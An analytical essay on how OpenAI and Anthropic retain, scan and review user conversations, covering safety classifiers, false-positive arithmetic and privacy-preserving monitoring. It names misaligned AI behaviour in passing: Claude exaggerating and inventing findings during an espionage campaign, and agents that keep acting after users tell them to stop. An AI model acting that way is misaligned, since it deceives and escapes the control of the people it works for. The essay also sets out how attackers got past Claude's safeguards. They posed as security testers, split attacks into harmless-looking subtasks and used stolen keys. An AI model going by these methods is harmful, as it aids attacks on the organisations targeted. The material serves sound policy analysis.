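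*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's 186-page report on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen customer accounts or access keys against the customers themselves. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This supports keeping some conversation history, but several cases are a weak basis for deciding how long to keep it.

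The blog also describes a case in which keeping transcripts was useful. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 outside workers who give feedback on the answers of Anthropic's models used them without the classifiers that block biological misuse. The setting that turned the classifiers off also stopped the recording of flags. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could run a new classifier over them later. Apart from deliberate tests, this flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A log of scores would not have helped because there were no scores, and a 30-day log would have covered little of the eleven-month gap. However, keeping these transcripts is easier to justify than keeping a customer's private chats, because they came from paid workers on a data-collection platform.

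### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

By default, OpenAI keeps business customers' abuse monitoring logs for 30 days. It may keep a log longer if the law requires it or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm", and the latter exception could cover many cases.

According to Anthropic, its business products that save conversations keep a chat until the user deletes it, and the company then removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. Anthropic may keep the text of flagged chats for up to two years, however, and their safety scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to its consumer plans.

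Keeping scores longer than conversations could harm users, even though a score reveals much less. The score records that an automated system once flagged someone as suspicious, and it can remain on file for five years after the text that might show the flag was wrong has been deleted. A novelist who wanted to contest an old score in the fourth year might have no text left to use as evidence.

Anthropic keeps consumers' ordinary chats longest when they allow it to train models on them. *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) sets that period at five years. Records of employees' use may also be kept for longer than they expect. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the company's Compliance API, which gives organisations access to records of their staff's use, covers sessions in tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines for six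 years by default, although an organisation can set another period. The API does not capture those sessions when zero data retention (ZDR) applies.

| Whose data | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI business customers on default terms | Abuse monitoring log | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic business users with saved chats | Chats | Until deletion, then up to 30 days |
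| Anthropic consumers who allow training | Chats | Five years |
| Anthropic users whose chats it flags | Text of the chats | Up to two years |
| Anthropic users whose chats it flags | Safety scores | Up to seven years |
| Staff covered by Anthropic's Compliance API | Transcripts of local sessions | Six years by default |

OpenAI's documentation from November 2026 also describes alternatives to the default log for business customers. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes prompts and responses from the log but lets the customer keep using features that store content. ZDR also removes them from the log, and turns off a setting that saves responses. A customer needs OpenAI's approval for either, and must take responsibility for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's rules. Both options have exceptions. Besides the one for suspected child abuse images, some features keep content such as uploaded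 files and saved conversations until the customer deletes it, even under ZDR.

OpenAI may withdraw these protections from a customer for a particular model, but it must give written notice first. It can then apply one of two substitutes.

Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and checks it with software. No person reviews the content unless the law requires it. For one of its interfaces, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests.

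Under Safety Retention, people can read only the content that classifiers mark as a possible violation. OpenAI may impose it if "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". The documentation sets no such condition for Private Retention, so a customer that has done nothing suspicious could apparently lose ZDR on a new model. OpenAI therefore gives approved customers ZDR by default but can suspend it. In June 2026, Anthropic instead made retention the default for its most capable models, and it later granted exceptions.

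### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic had been preparing the change for months. According to its safety roadmap, staff sent leaders an internal report on 29 March about how different retention policies could improve the company's safeguards. On 5 May, Anthropic announced "a major project to improve our data retention practices" for certain future models.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners only and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the public. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and responses for both, including when customers reached them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for consumers, because the company was already keeping their chats. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on retention to use the new models, but they could do so in a separate workspace and keep ZDR everywhere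 else.

Anthropic's main reason for keeping the data was to detect patterns across many requests. It also said, in an announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, that the data would help it "identify and reduce false positives". Privacy advocates should take this second reason seriously, because a provider that has deleted the evidence can't easily find out whom it wrongly flagged.

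Anthropic paired the rule with limits on staff access, and eligible customers could also add their own encryption keys. Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases", and it limits the exceptions to flagged content and legal duties. Critics focused on the word "almost". In lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter read it as permission to keep data for as long as Anthropic liked, and pointed out that a programmer using an AI agent might hand over an entire codebase. That reading goes too far given those limits, but Anthropic now describes the period as a 30-day minimum.

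Customers also got conflicting information about where the data would go. In a July version of its help page, Anthropic told customers of Amazon's cloud service that retained data "stays in AWS". Amazon warned them in its launch announcement, as quoted on the forum site Hacker News, that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". Both could be true if the data sat on Amazon's servers but under Anthropic's control, though a hospital's lawyers, for example, would still want to know which company could access it.

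Some customers limited their use of Claude Fable 5 or declined to use it because Anthropic would retain their data. On 10 June, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) relayed a report in The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, the worry was that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, an investigation could expose Microsoft's customer data or corporate details to a rival. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use the model. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its secret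 test questions would have ended up in Anthropic's log.

The security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, however, endorsed the rule on Anthropic's help page. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for being open about how it handled and kept data. Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* preserves the page's original wording.

It is hard to judge how much business the retention rule cost Anthropic in its first weeks, because nobody could use the models for much of that time. Lutkus (2026) reports in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that Anthropic withdrew them on the evening of 12 June after the US government intervened. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the rule unchanged, and Lutkus advised people in law, medicine and finance to be as careful as before.

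In its August risk report, Anthropic said it expected the retention rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", in a passage that Axios quotes. It still considered retention essential for stopping attacks that span many requests. Five days later, OpenAI previewed its competing product, which it was testing with early customers.

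The next day, news came out that Anthropic would change course. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, appeared to confirm on X that monitoring would move to customers' own infrastructure. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reported that the 30-day period would probably stay.

Anthropic made the change official on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company presented its new safeguards as equivalent to zero data retention (ZDR) while still letting it police malicious use. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready.

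According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Their objections to data retention were mostly practical. A company that adds another supplier with access to sensitive data has to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Many firms also face strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not qualify. These customers generally accepted that retention had safety value, but they couldn't use a model that required it.

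The temporary ZDR option was still in place after the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It covers a customer's internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic still runs its immediate checks on each request and can withdraw the option, for example in response to misuse.

Anthropic exempted some of its largest customers from retention less than three weeks after claiming it was essential, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. A well-known bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack, but Anthropic's own risk report had emphasised attacks through stolen accounts and keys, and a thief who steals a bank's key is also covered by the bank's ZDR. Either Anthropic accepted that extra risk for a few months to keep its customers, or its immediate checks catch more misuse than it had suggested.

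Anthropic's published cases do not settle this. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all of it on the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos and credited their safeguards. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but the cases do not show the June rule catching anyone, because it did not apply to the models on which Anthropic caught attackers.

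### Whether safety logs stay separate from training

A safety log is easier to accept if the provider uses it only for safety. Training models on it is tempting, though, because real conversations are valuable and the provider already has them.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best overview of what companies allow themselves to do. It covers the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed links to more specific policies, and opened new accounts to see what users see. This gave them 28 documents. They sorted the provisions by hand into categories drawn from California's privacy law and parts of the GDPR, and added new categories for AI training. A second researcher checked each person's work.

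All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The researchers had to infer this for Amazon from a notice in the chatbot, because its written policies did not cover the matter. Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but it switched to an opt-out before the paper was published, and the paper reflects the change. The companies typically excluded business customers' data. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying organisations get privacy by default, while consumers have to request it and may not be able to get it.

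Their comparison table marks Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but in the text they write that all six companies appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. The stated retention periods varied widely. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but for three years if a human reviewer had seen them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Meta promised only that it would keep information for as long as it needed it for its products, its legal obligations or the protection of its own or others' interests.

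The study acknowledges most of its limits. Policies change often, and the ones it examined are now more than a year old. They also show what a company has reserved the right to do, which may be more than it actually does. Even so, a user who wanted to know how OpenAI handled chats would have had to read at least six documents, so the gaps are partly the companies' fault.

For business customers, the providers separate safety from training, at least in their written policies. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its business interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule, it promised not to use the retained data to train new Claude models or "for any non-safety-related purpose", and it states that it has never trained on business data without explicit permission. The promise still allows Anthropic to use the data to improve safety classifiers.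 Many customers would accept that, but it is a form of training, and because Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, it is not clearly separate from training Claude models.

For consumers, the separation mostly depends on a setting. If a user turns off model improvement, Anthropic will not use their past or future chats in later training. Turning it off does not remove data from models Anthropic has already trained or is currently training. Anthropic never uses incognito chats to improve Claude.

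Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an older statement of its practices, excluded flagged chats from the company's promise not to train on users' conversations. If the system wrongly flagged a crime novelist's chats, the novelist could lose both the short retention period and the protection against training. Yet someone the provider has misjudged has a better claim than most to have the record deleted.

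Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days when users opt out, which suggests that it doesn't need five years of ordinary chats to keep its service safe. The argument about attackers therefore can't justify the five-year period. A provider that already keeps consumers' chats for training has little reason to find out how short a safety log could be.

Business customers gave Anthropic such a reason within three months, because they could refuse to buy. A promise not to train on their data was not enough for many of them, since thieves can steal stored logs and courts can order a company to preserve them or hand them over. Individual users have the same worries and much less bargaining power. OpenAI's ZDR controls do not cover its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, so someone who discusses an illness with ChatGPT on a Plus plan cannot get the protection OpenAI offers an approved insurance company.

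## Scanning conversations and having people read them

No one reads most of the conversations in a provider's log. Software scores them, and people read some of those with high scores. The number of innocent users' chats that strangers read depends on how often the software is wrong and how rare real attackers are.

### From a score to a decision

The provider sets a threshold for its safety classifier's scores and sends exchanges that score above it to a second automated check, which is slower but more accurate. If the second check also flags the exchange, the system can block the answer or pass the conversation to a human reviewer, who dismisses the flag or takes action against the account. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision as much as a technical one, because a lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more harmless users.

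*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated steps of a system built at Anthropic to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal calculations into a score. The model has to do those calculations anyway to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe updates the score as the model writes and averages over neighbouring words, so that one alarming word does not push the score over the threshold. If the score does pass the threshold, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, also scores the exchange. The system combines the two scores with roughly equal weight and stops the answer if the result is too high.

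This system blocks answers without involving a person. A chemist whom it wrongly blocks knows she didn't get an answer. If a provider sends her conversation to a reviewer instead, she gets her answer, but a stranger reads what she wrote and she may never find out. Users can therefore infer little from a low rate of blocked answers about how often people read their chats.

Human review can also protect users from automated mistakes. OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if there are signs of serious self-harm, but trained reviewers look at the case first. This review might prevent a school essay about suicide from leading to a frightening message to the family, but it also means that someone at OpenAI reads what the teenager wrote, even if the alarm was false.

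In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warns users of this in the interface. Christakis recommends that, where feasible, providers notify users when their conversations are sent for review, or give them a log of who has had access. An immediate notice would warn a real attacker. A notice sent after a reviewer has dismissed the flag would carry much less risk, although it could still help someone test what gets flagged.

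Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that some of the six American developers that King and colleagues studied let people read transcripts to help train models. This reading is not for safety, so the need to catch attackers does not justify it.

### How often classifiers are wrong

False positives and missed attacks are both hard to measure on real traffic, because nobody knows which exchanges are harmful without examining them.

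Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, recording what it would have blocked. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the false positive rate cannot be much higher. It is probably not much lower either, because few people ask for help with weapons of mass destruction.

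The paper compares this with a rate of 0.38% for an earlier system, which suggests a reduction of almost nine-tenths. Its own comparison of four versions shows a smaller improvement:

| Version | Share of live queries flagged | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 0.073% | 19 | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 9 | 150 |
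| Two-stage check | 0.036% | 9 | 28 |
| Two-stage check with a probe | 0.050% | 5 | 3.5 |

The final version flags more queries than the two before it, but it costs far less to run and seems harder to defeat. Its greater resistance is uncertain because testers found only one serious weakness in it. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

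These tests measure how much work it takes to beat the system rather than the share of real attacks it misses. The closest estimate of that share comes from about 7,000 recorded attempts to get around safeguards. The probe alone let about 1.4% of them succeed when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats in WildChat, a public collection. A new kind of attack could succeed more often. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, so its mistakes affect scientists more than an average over all users would suggest.

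Classifiers for fraud or harassment have to make vaguer distinctions than classifiers for weapons, which are a fairly narrow subject. In an older study, *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) asked Claude to rate how concerning a sample of conversations was and compared its ratings with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two mostly agreed on which groups of conversations looked worst, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their characters' combat statistics. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group that sought unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

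Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct. This was reasonable because their human reviewers had largely agreed with Claude on a set of 200 conversations, but comparing the classifiers with Claude would not reveal any mistakes they shared.

### A hundred dangerous conversations in 100 million

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when it looks for something rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100 million conversations are dangerous, and the provider's filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second check then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. These numbers are invented, but the filter's error rates are of the same order as those Cunningham and colleagues measured.

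| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| After the filter | 95 | about 100,000 |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 1,000 |

After the filter alone, about one flag in 1,050 is correct. A provider that banned every flagged user would punish about 100,000 innocent people to stop 95 dangerous ones. After the second check, about one in 13 of the conversations that reviewers read is dangerous. But the second check discards nine or ten dangerous conversations, in addition to the five that the filter missed.

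If the danger is a mass-casualty attack, it seems reasonable for reviewers to read 12 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. The average user's risk is tiny, since reviewers read only one harmless conversation in 100,000. But a virologist or a security tester may trigger a flag every month, while a poet may never trigger one. Reviewers may also see more than the flagged conversation, because OpenAI's reviewers look at the user's behaviour over time. A thousand false flags could expose several thousand conversations.

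The result depends heavily on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both react to the same words, the second will keep many of the first one's false flags. If it keeps 20% of them instead of 1%, reviewers would read about 20,000 harmless conversations, or more than 230 for each dangerous one. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less on attempted attacks than two separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to combine checks that work in different ways.

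The share of flags that are correct depends just as much on how common the misuse is. Suppose the provider looks for ordinary fraud and 10,000 of the 100 million conversations involve it. With the same error rates, reviewers would receive about 8,550 correct flags and still only 1,000 false ones, so about nine in ten flags would be correct. Flags are therefore less reliable for the rare catastrophes that providers most often use to justify human review than for common kinds of misuse.

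A provider should also judge each tightening of the filter separately. Suppose it lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 99 dangerous conversations instead of 95, but wrongly flags 1% of the rest instead of 0.1%. After the second check, reviewers would find about four more dangerous conversations and read about 9,000 more harmless ones. Overall, they would still read a little over 100 harmless conversations for each dangerous one, but they would read about 2,500 for each additional dangerous one found. The second ratio matters more under a proportionality test, because the provider could have kept the old threshold.

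Outsiders could check such claims if providers published the share of human reviews that end in dismissal for each kind of harm. Publishing these figures would reveal very little about how the classifiers work.

### Whether users hold back

Monitoring can also affect people whose chats nobody reads. The fear of being watched can deter people from lawful speech or enquiry, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Someone who decides not to ask a chatbot about an abortion or a drug problem loses whatever help it would have given, and counts of false positives don't include that loss.

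The evidence about chatbot users is limited. Christakis writes that uncertainty about confidentiality leads people to censor themselves, avoid the most valuable uses, or reveal too much because they wrongly assume they are safe. The research he cites supports the last claim more than the others. It finds that people share intimate information with chatbots at least as readily as with other people, partly because they feel anonymous and expect no judgement. In one of the studies, by Ive and colleagues, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

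Users who do not know about the monitoring cannot hold back because of it, so for now any chilling effect probably falls mostly on people who follow the subject, such as lawyers, journalists and security researchers. It may spread as others read news stories about banned users and calls to the police and learn what happens to their chats.

The best-known measurements of chilling effects come from online services other than chatbots. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. The size of that fall is a poor guide to how chatbot users respond to monitoring by a company's safety team, because the service and who is monitoring it are both different. But the finding shows that people can react to surveillance even when they are only reading.

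Users' right to know that people may read their chats is in tension with their freedom to ask questions. Gemini's warning advises users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see, which is honest but also encourages self-censorship. Omitting the warning would keep users talking freely only by leaving them misinformed. A better notice would explain what leads a person to read a chat and how rarely that happens, but the provider needs the figures to write it.

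### What monitoring has caught

The strongest public evidence for monitoring is the cases that providers say it exposed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

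The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying some of the organisations affected.

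This case supports the argument for analysis across conversations, but it also shows the limits of monitoring, since a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic does not say whether it detected the group from the text of the requests or from their timing. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, which no human could do, and a provider can detect that without reading the conversations. But ordinary automated software can be just as fast, so investigators could at most use timing to choose which accounts to examine.

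Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted roughly 50 organisations in education, energy, healthcare, government and other fields. They took students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Their AI agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and kept notes so that each session could resume where the last ended. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

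The company also identified two of the people involved as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The company does not explain how it learned this. An investigation could uncover just as much about an innocent security student before the company cleared her, and more readers would worry about her privacy than about that of people who steal students' records.

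Several attackers in the same report used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. An investigator who opens such an account may therefore read the victim's conversations along with the attacker's, and an automatic ban would punish the victim.

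These reports show that monitoring finds some serious attacks, but they are a poor guide to how much monitoring is worthwhile. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it says they are not typical. The reports do not include the number of attacks that went undetected or the number of innocent accounts that investigators examined.

It is also uncertain how much harm monitoring prevented. A banned group can move to another company's model or run one on its own computers, where Anthropic cannot see what it does. Some attacks might have failed anyway. In the 2025 campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

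Providers could estimate how much monitoring misses by having outside testers run disguised attacks from ordinary accounts and recording what share it finds. The weapons classifiers already undergo tests of this kind, but those tests measure whether a safeguard blocks an answer, not whether investigators would notice a campaign that lasts for weeks.

### Monitoring the model instead of the user

A provider may also examine conversations to find out how its own model behaves, for example whether it lies, flatters users, ignores instructions, or takes actions nobody asked for. The provider examines the same text as it would when looking for misuse, but it does not suspect any user of wrongdoing.

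The difference affects how much it has to read. Every user of a model talks to the same system, so a fault in a few conversations is evidence about all the others. If a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations and the provider examines *n* of them at random, then

chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A sample of 30,000 conversations, or 0.03% of the 100 million in the earlier example, has a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The same sample would be nearly useless for catching dangerous users, because it would have about a 3% chance of including any of the 100 dangerous conversations. A provider learns nothing about one attacker's chats from another's, so it has to scan everyone's chats if it wants to catch attackers.

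Monitoring the model is therefore much easier to defend under a proportionality test. The provider can take a small sample of conversations, remove the names and account numbers, and delete the text afterwards. If it finds a problem, it corrects the model, and no user loses an account. Because these less intrusive methods work, a provider that linked the sample to named users would struggle to show that this was necessary.

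The advantage is smaller if the fault is very rare. To have the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, the provider would need to examine about 30 million. Also, a person who reads an unnamed woman's account of her divorce intrudes on her privacy, even if the reader is interested only in the chatbot's replies.

Monitoring the model and monitoring users can also overlap. If a model gives exact quantities to someone planning a poisoning, the conversation shows both a fault in the model and a crime in preparation. A provider that banned users over conversations it had sampled to study the model would be monitoring users as well. It could prevent this by forbidding staff to trace a sampled conversation to an account unless someone's life is in danger.

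Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise the assistant's conduct in every conversation, it will find something to criticise, however small, in all of them. The company recommends always letting Claude answer that nothing was notable. This advice also applies to software that looks for faults in users, where a forced answer could put an innocent person under suspicion.

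### Studying conversations in aggregate

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is a system for learning what people do with Claude without anyone reading their chats. Claude first summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Claude then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that contains private information. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help debugging code, but not who they are or what they wrote.

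Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. An AI auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions. The auditor had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test examples. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at the same rate 100 million would cost about $49,000. Human labour used to limit how many conversations a company could examine, but at these prices the remaining limits are the company's own rules and the law.

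In 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR design their own studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that each team received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in more than half of its sample, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In many of these conversations, people asked for professional guidance, often on law or money. A provider can use aggregate results like these to learn about sensitive uses without reading about any one person's legal or financial problems.

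Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them, and the specialists failed. But the audit covered only the data that Anthropic shares with outsiders, and it assumed an attacker who works from published results. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker who also plants conversations in the system can defeat the system's protections. In a local copy, the attack extracted medical histories from up to 65% of synthetic target chats. Anthropic considers this impractical on its real service because the attacker would have to guess when a study was taking place and get past random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance.

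Anthropic also uses Clio to identify people who misuse its models, with fewer privacy protections. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that the tool gives employees no access to raw conversations, but that describes its use for research. In safety investigations, according to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The company does not ban anyone based on Clio's groupings alone, so people review the conversations before it acts.

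In this form, Clio has found abuse that no single conversation would reveal. One network of automated accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and none of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about American politics and voting, used Clio to group them, and had its safety staff review the groups. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. To find this activity, Anthropic had software sort through many people's political conversations, most of them harmless. Political opinions are among the data that the GDPR protects most strictly.

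Clio also cannot replace a classifier for the most serious dangers, because it finds patterns that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. A provider that wants to find 100 dangerous conversations among 100 million still has to check all 100 million.

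## Monitoring designed so that the provider cannot read the content

A provider can check all conversations for misuse without letting its staff read them. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing and Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which both aim to do this for business customers. Software looks for patterns across many conversations, while the text stays in the customer's storage or is encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic introduced its system in response to customers who objected to the June retention rule.

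Both companies say customers can now have privacy and misuse detection together. Whether this is true depends on how well the companies can prevent their staff from accessing data that their software still has to process.

### Keys, sealed hardware and proof of the code

One protection is to let the customer control the encryption key, since encrypted text is unreadable without it. OpenAI offers this as Enterprise Key Management. OpenAI generates a data key that encrypts the content, and the customer's account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft holds a master key that encrypts the data key. To open a stored conversation, OpenAI's software must first have the customer's key service decrypt the data key. A thief who copied OpenAI's disks could not read the content, and the customer could cut off OpenAI's access. OpenAI warns that content encrypted this way stays "permanently inaccessible" without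 the key.

In practice, a message must be decrypted before a model can answer it or a classifier can score it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they have been far too slow for large language models. The text therefore has to be readable at some point in a computer's memory, where whoever controls the computer could copy it.

Confidential computing closes most of this gap. The processor isolates an area of memory, encrypts it, and prevents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and the machine's administrators from reading it. Text arrives encrypted, the processor decrypts it inside the isolated area, and only the output that the program is written to send leaves that area.

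Remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running inside the protected hardware. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's key service compares this fingerprint with that of an approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match. If an engineer added a line that copied conversations to a staff folder, the fingerprint would change and the key service would withhold the decryption key.

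Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code monitors only what it should. A program written to report every mention of a trade union would pass the check as easily as one that reports only cyberattacks. Someone independent therefore has to read the code, and reread it after each update. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have broken the security of several generations of this hardware.

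*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that these tools can support strong safeguards "without making routine human access the default". It also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. In each case, a person may need to see or change something that the hardware is meant to keep sealed.

Both companies' announcements of their new systems describe customer-held storage and customer-managed keys, but mention neither confidential computing nor attestation. Tetali discusses both but does not say that Private Safety Processing uses them. Unless a system uses them, its customers have to trust the company's account of what happens to the text after the software decrypts it.

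### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Suppose a hospital sends its staff's questions to an OpenAI model under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI already ran classifiers on each such exchange before discarding the text. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on 19 August and began to roll out on 22 September, adds a memory that persists between exchanges.

The consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* summarises OpenAI's implementation guide for customers. The system creates a record when a safety classifier refers an exchange or a sampling policy selects one. It encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the hospital's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must set up its storage so that nothing deletes it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If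 the hospital has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record. This implies that OpenAI's key is otherwise enough, so a customer that wants more than OpenAI's promise not to read the record needs customer-managed keys.

Software can then examine related records together for signs of an attack. OpenAI also wants to detect when an AI agent keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. In that case, the user has done nothing wrong and would probably be glad to know.

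When the software identifies a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, but no text. It can use these to decide whether to take action against the customer. The hospital gets a fuller alert and investigates using the information in its own systems. If the hospital's security team was only testing its defences, the hospital can explain this to OpenAI and may share the relevant conversations to support an appeal. The announcement sets no deadline for OpenAI to respond.

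OpenAI makes its decision without reading the text, so the most convincing way for a wrongly flagged customer to appeal is usually to show OpenAI the text, which means giving up the confidentiality the customer signed up for. A hospital or law firm may have no right to do this, because the confidential information belongs to its patients or clients. An outside reviewer bound by the same professional duties could help, but OpenAI does not offer one in its announcement.

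OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. A small company might find this easier to run, but it would rely entirely on the keys for protection. A customer that holds the records can also control access to the storage.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that the early customers included Microsoft and Databricks. The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to announce the system before publishing the technical details.

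### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system was in public beta by 25 November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers store prompts and responses in their own cloud account, where they set the access rules, keep an audit log and can use their own encryption keys. Once the data is there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.

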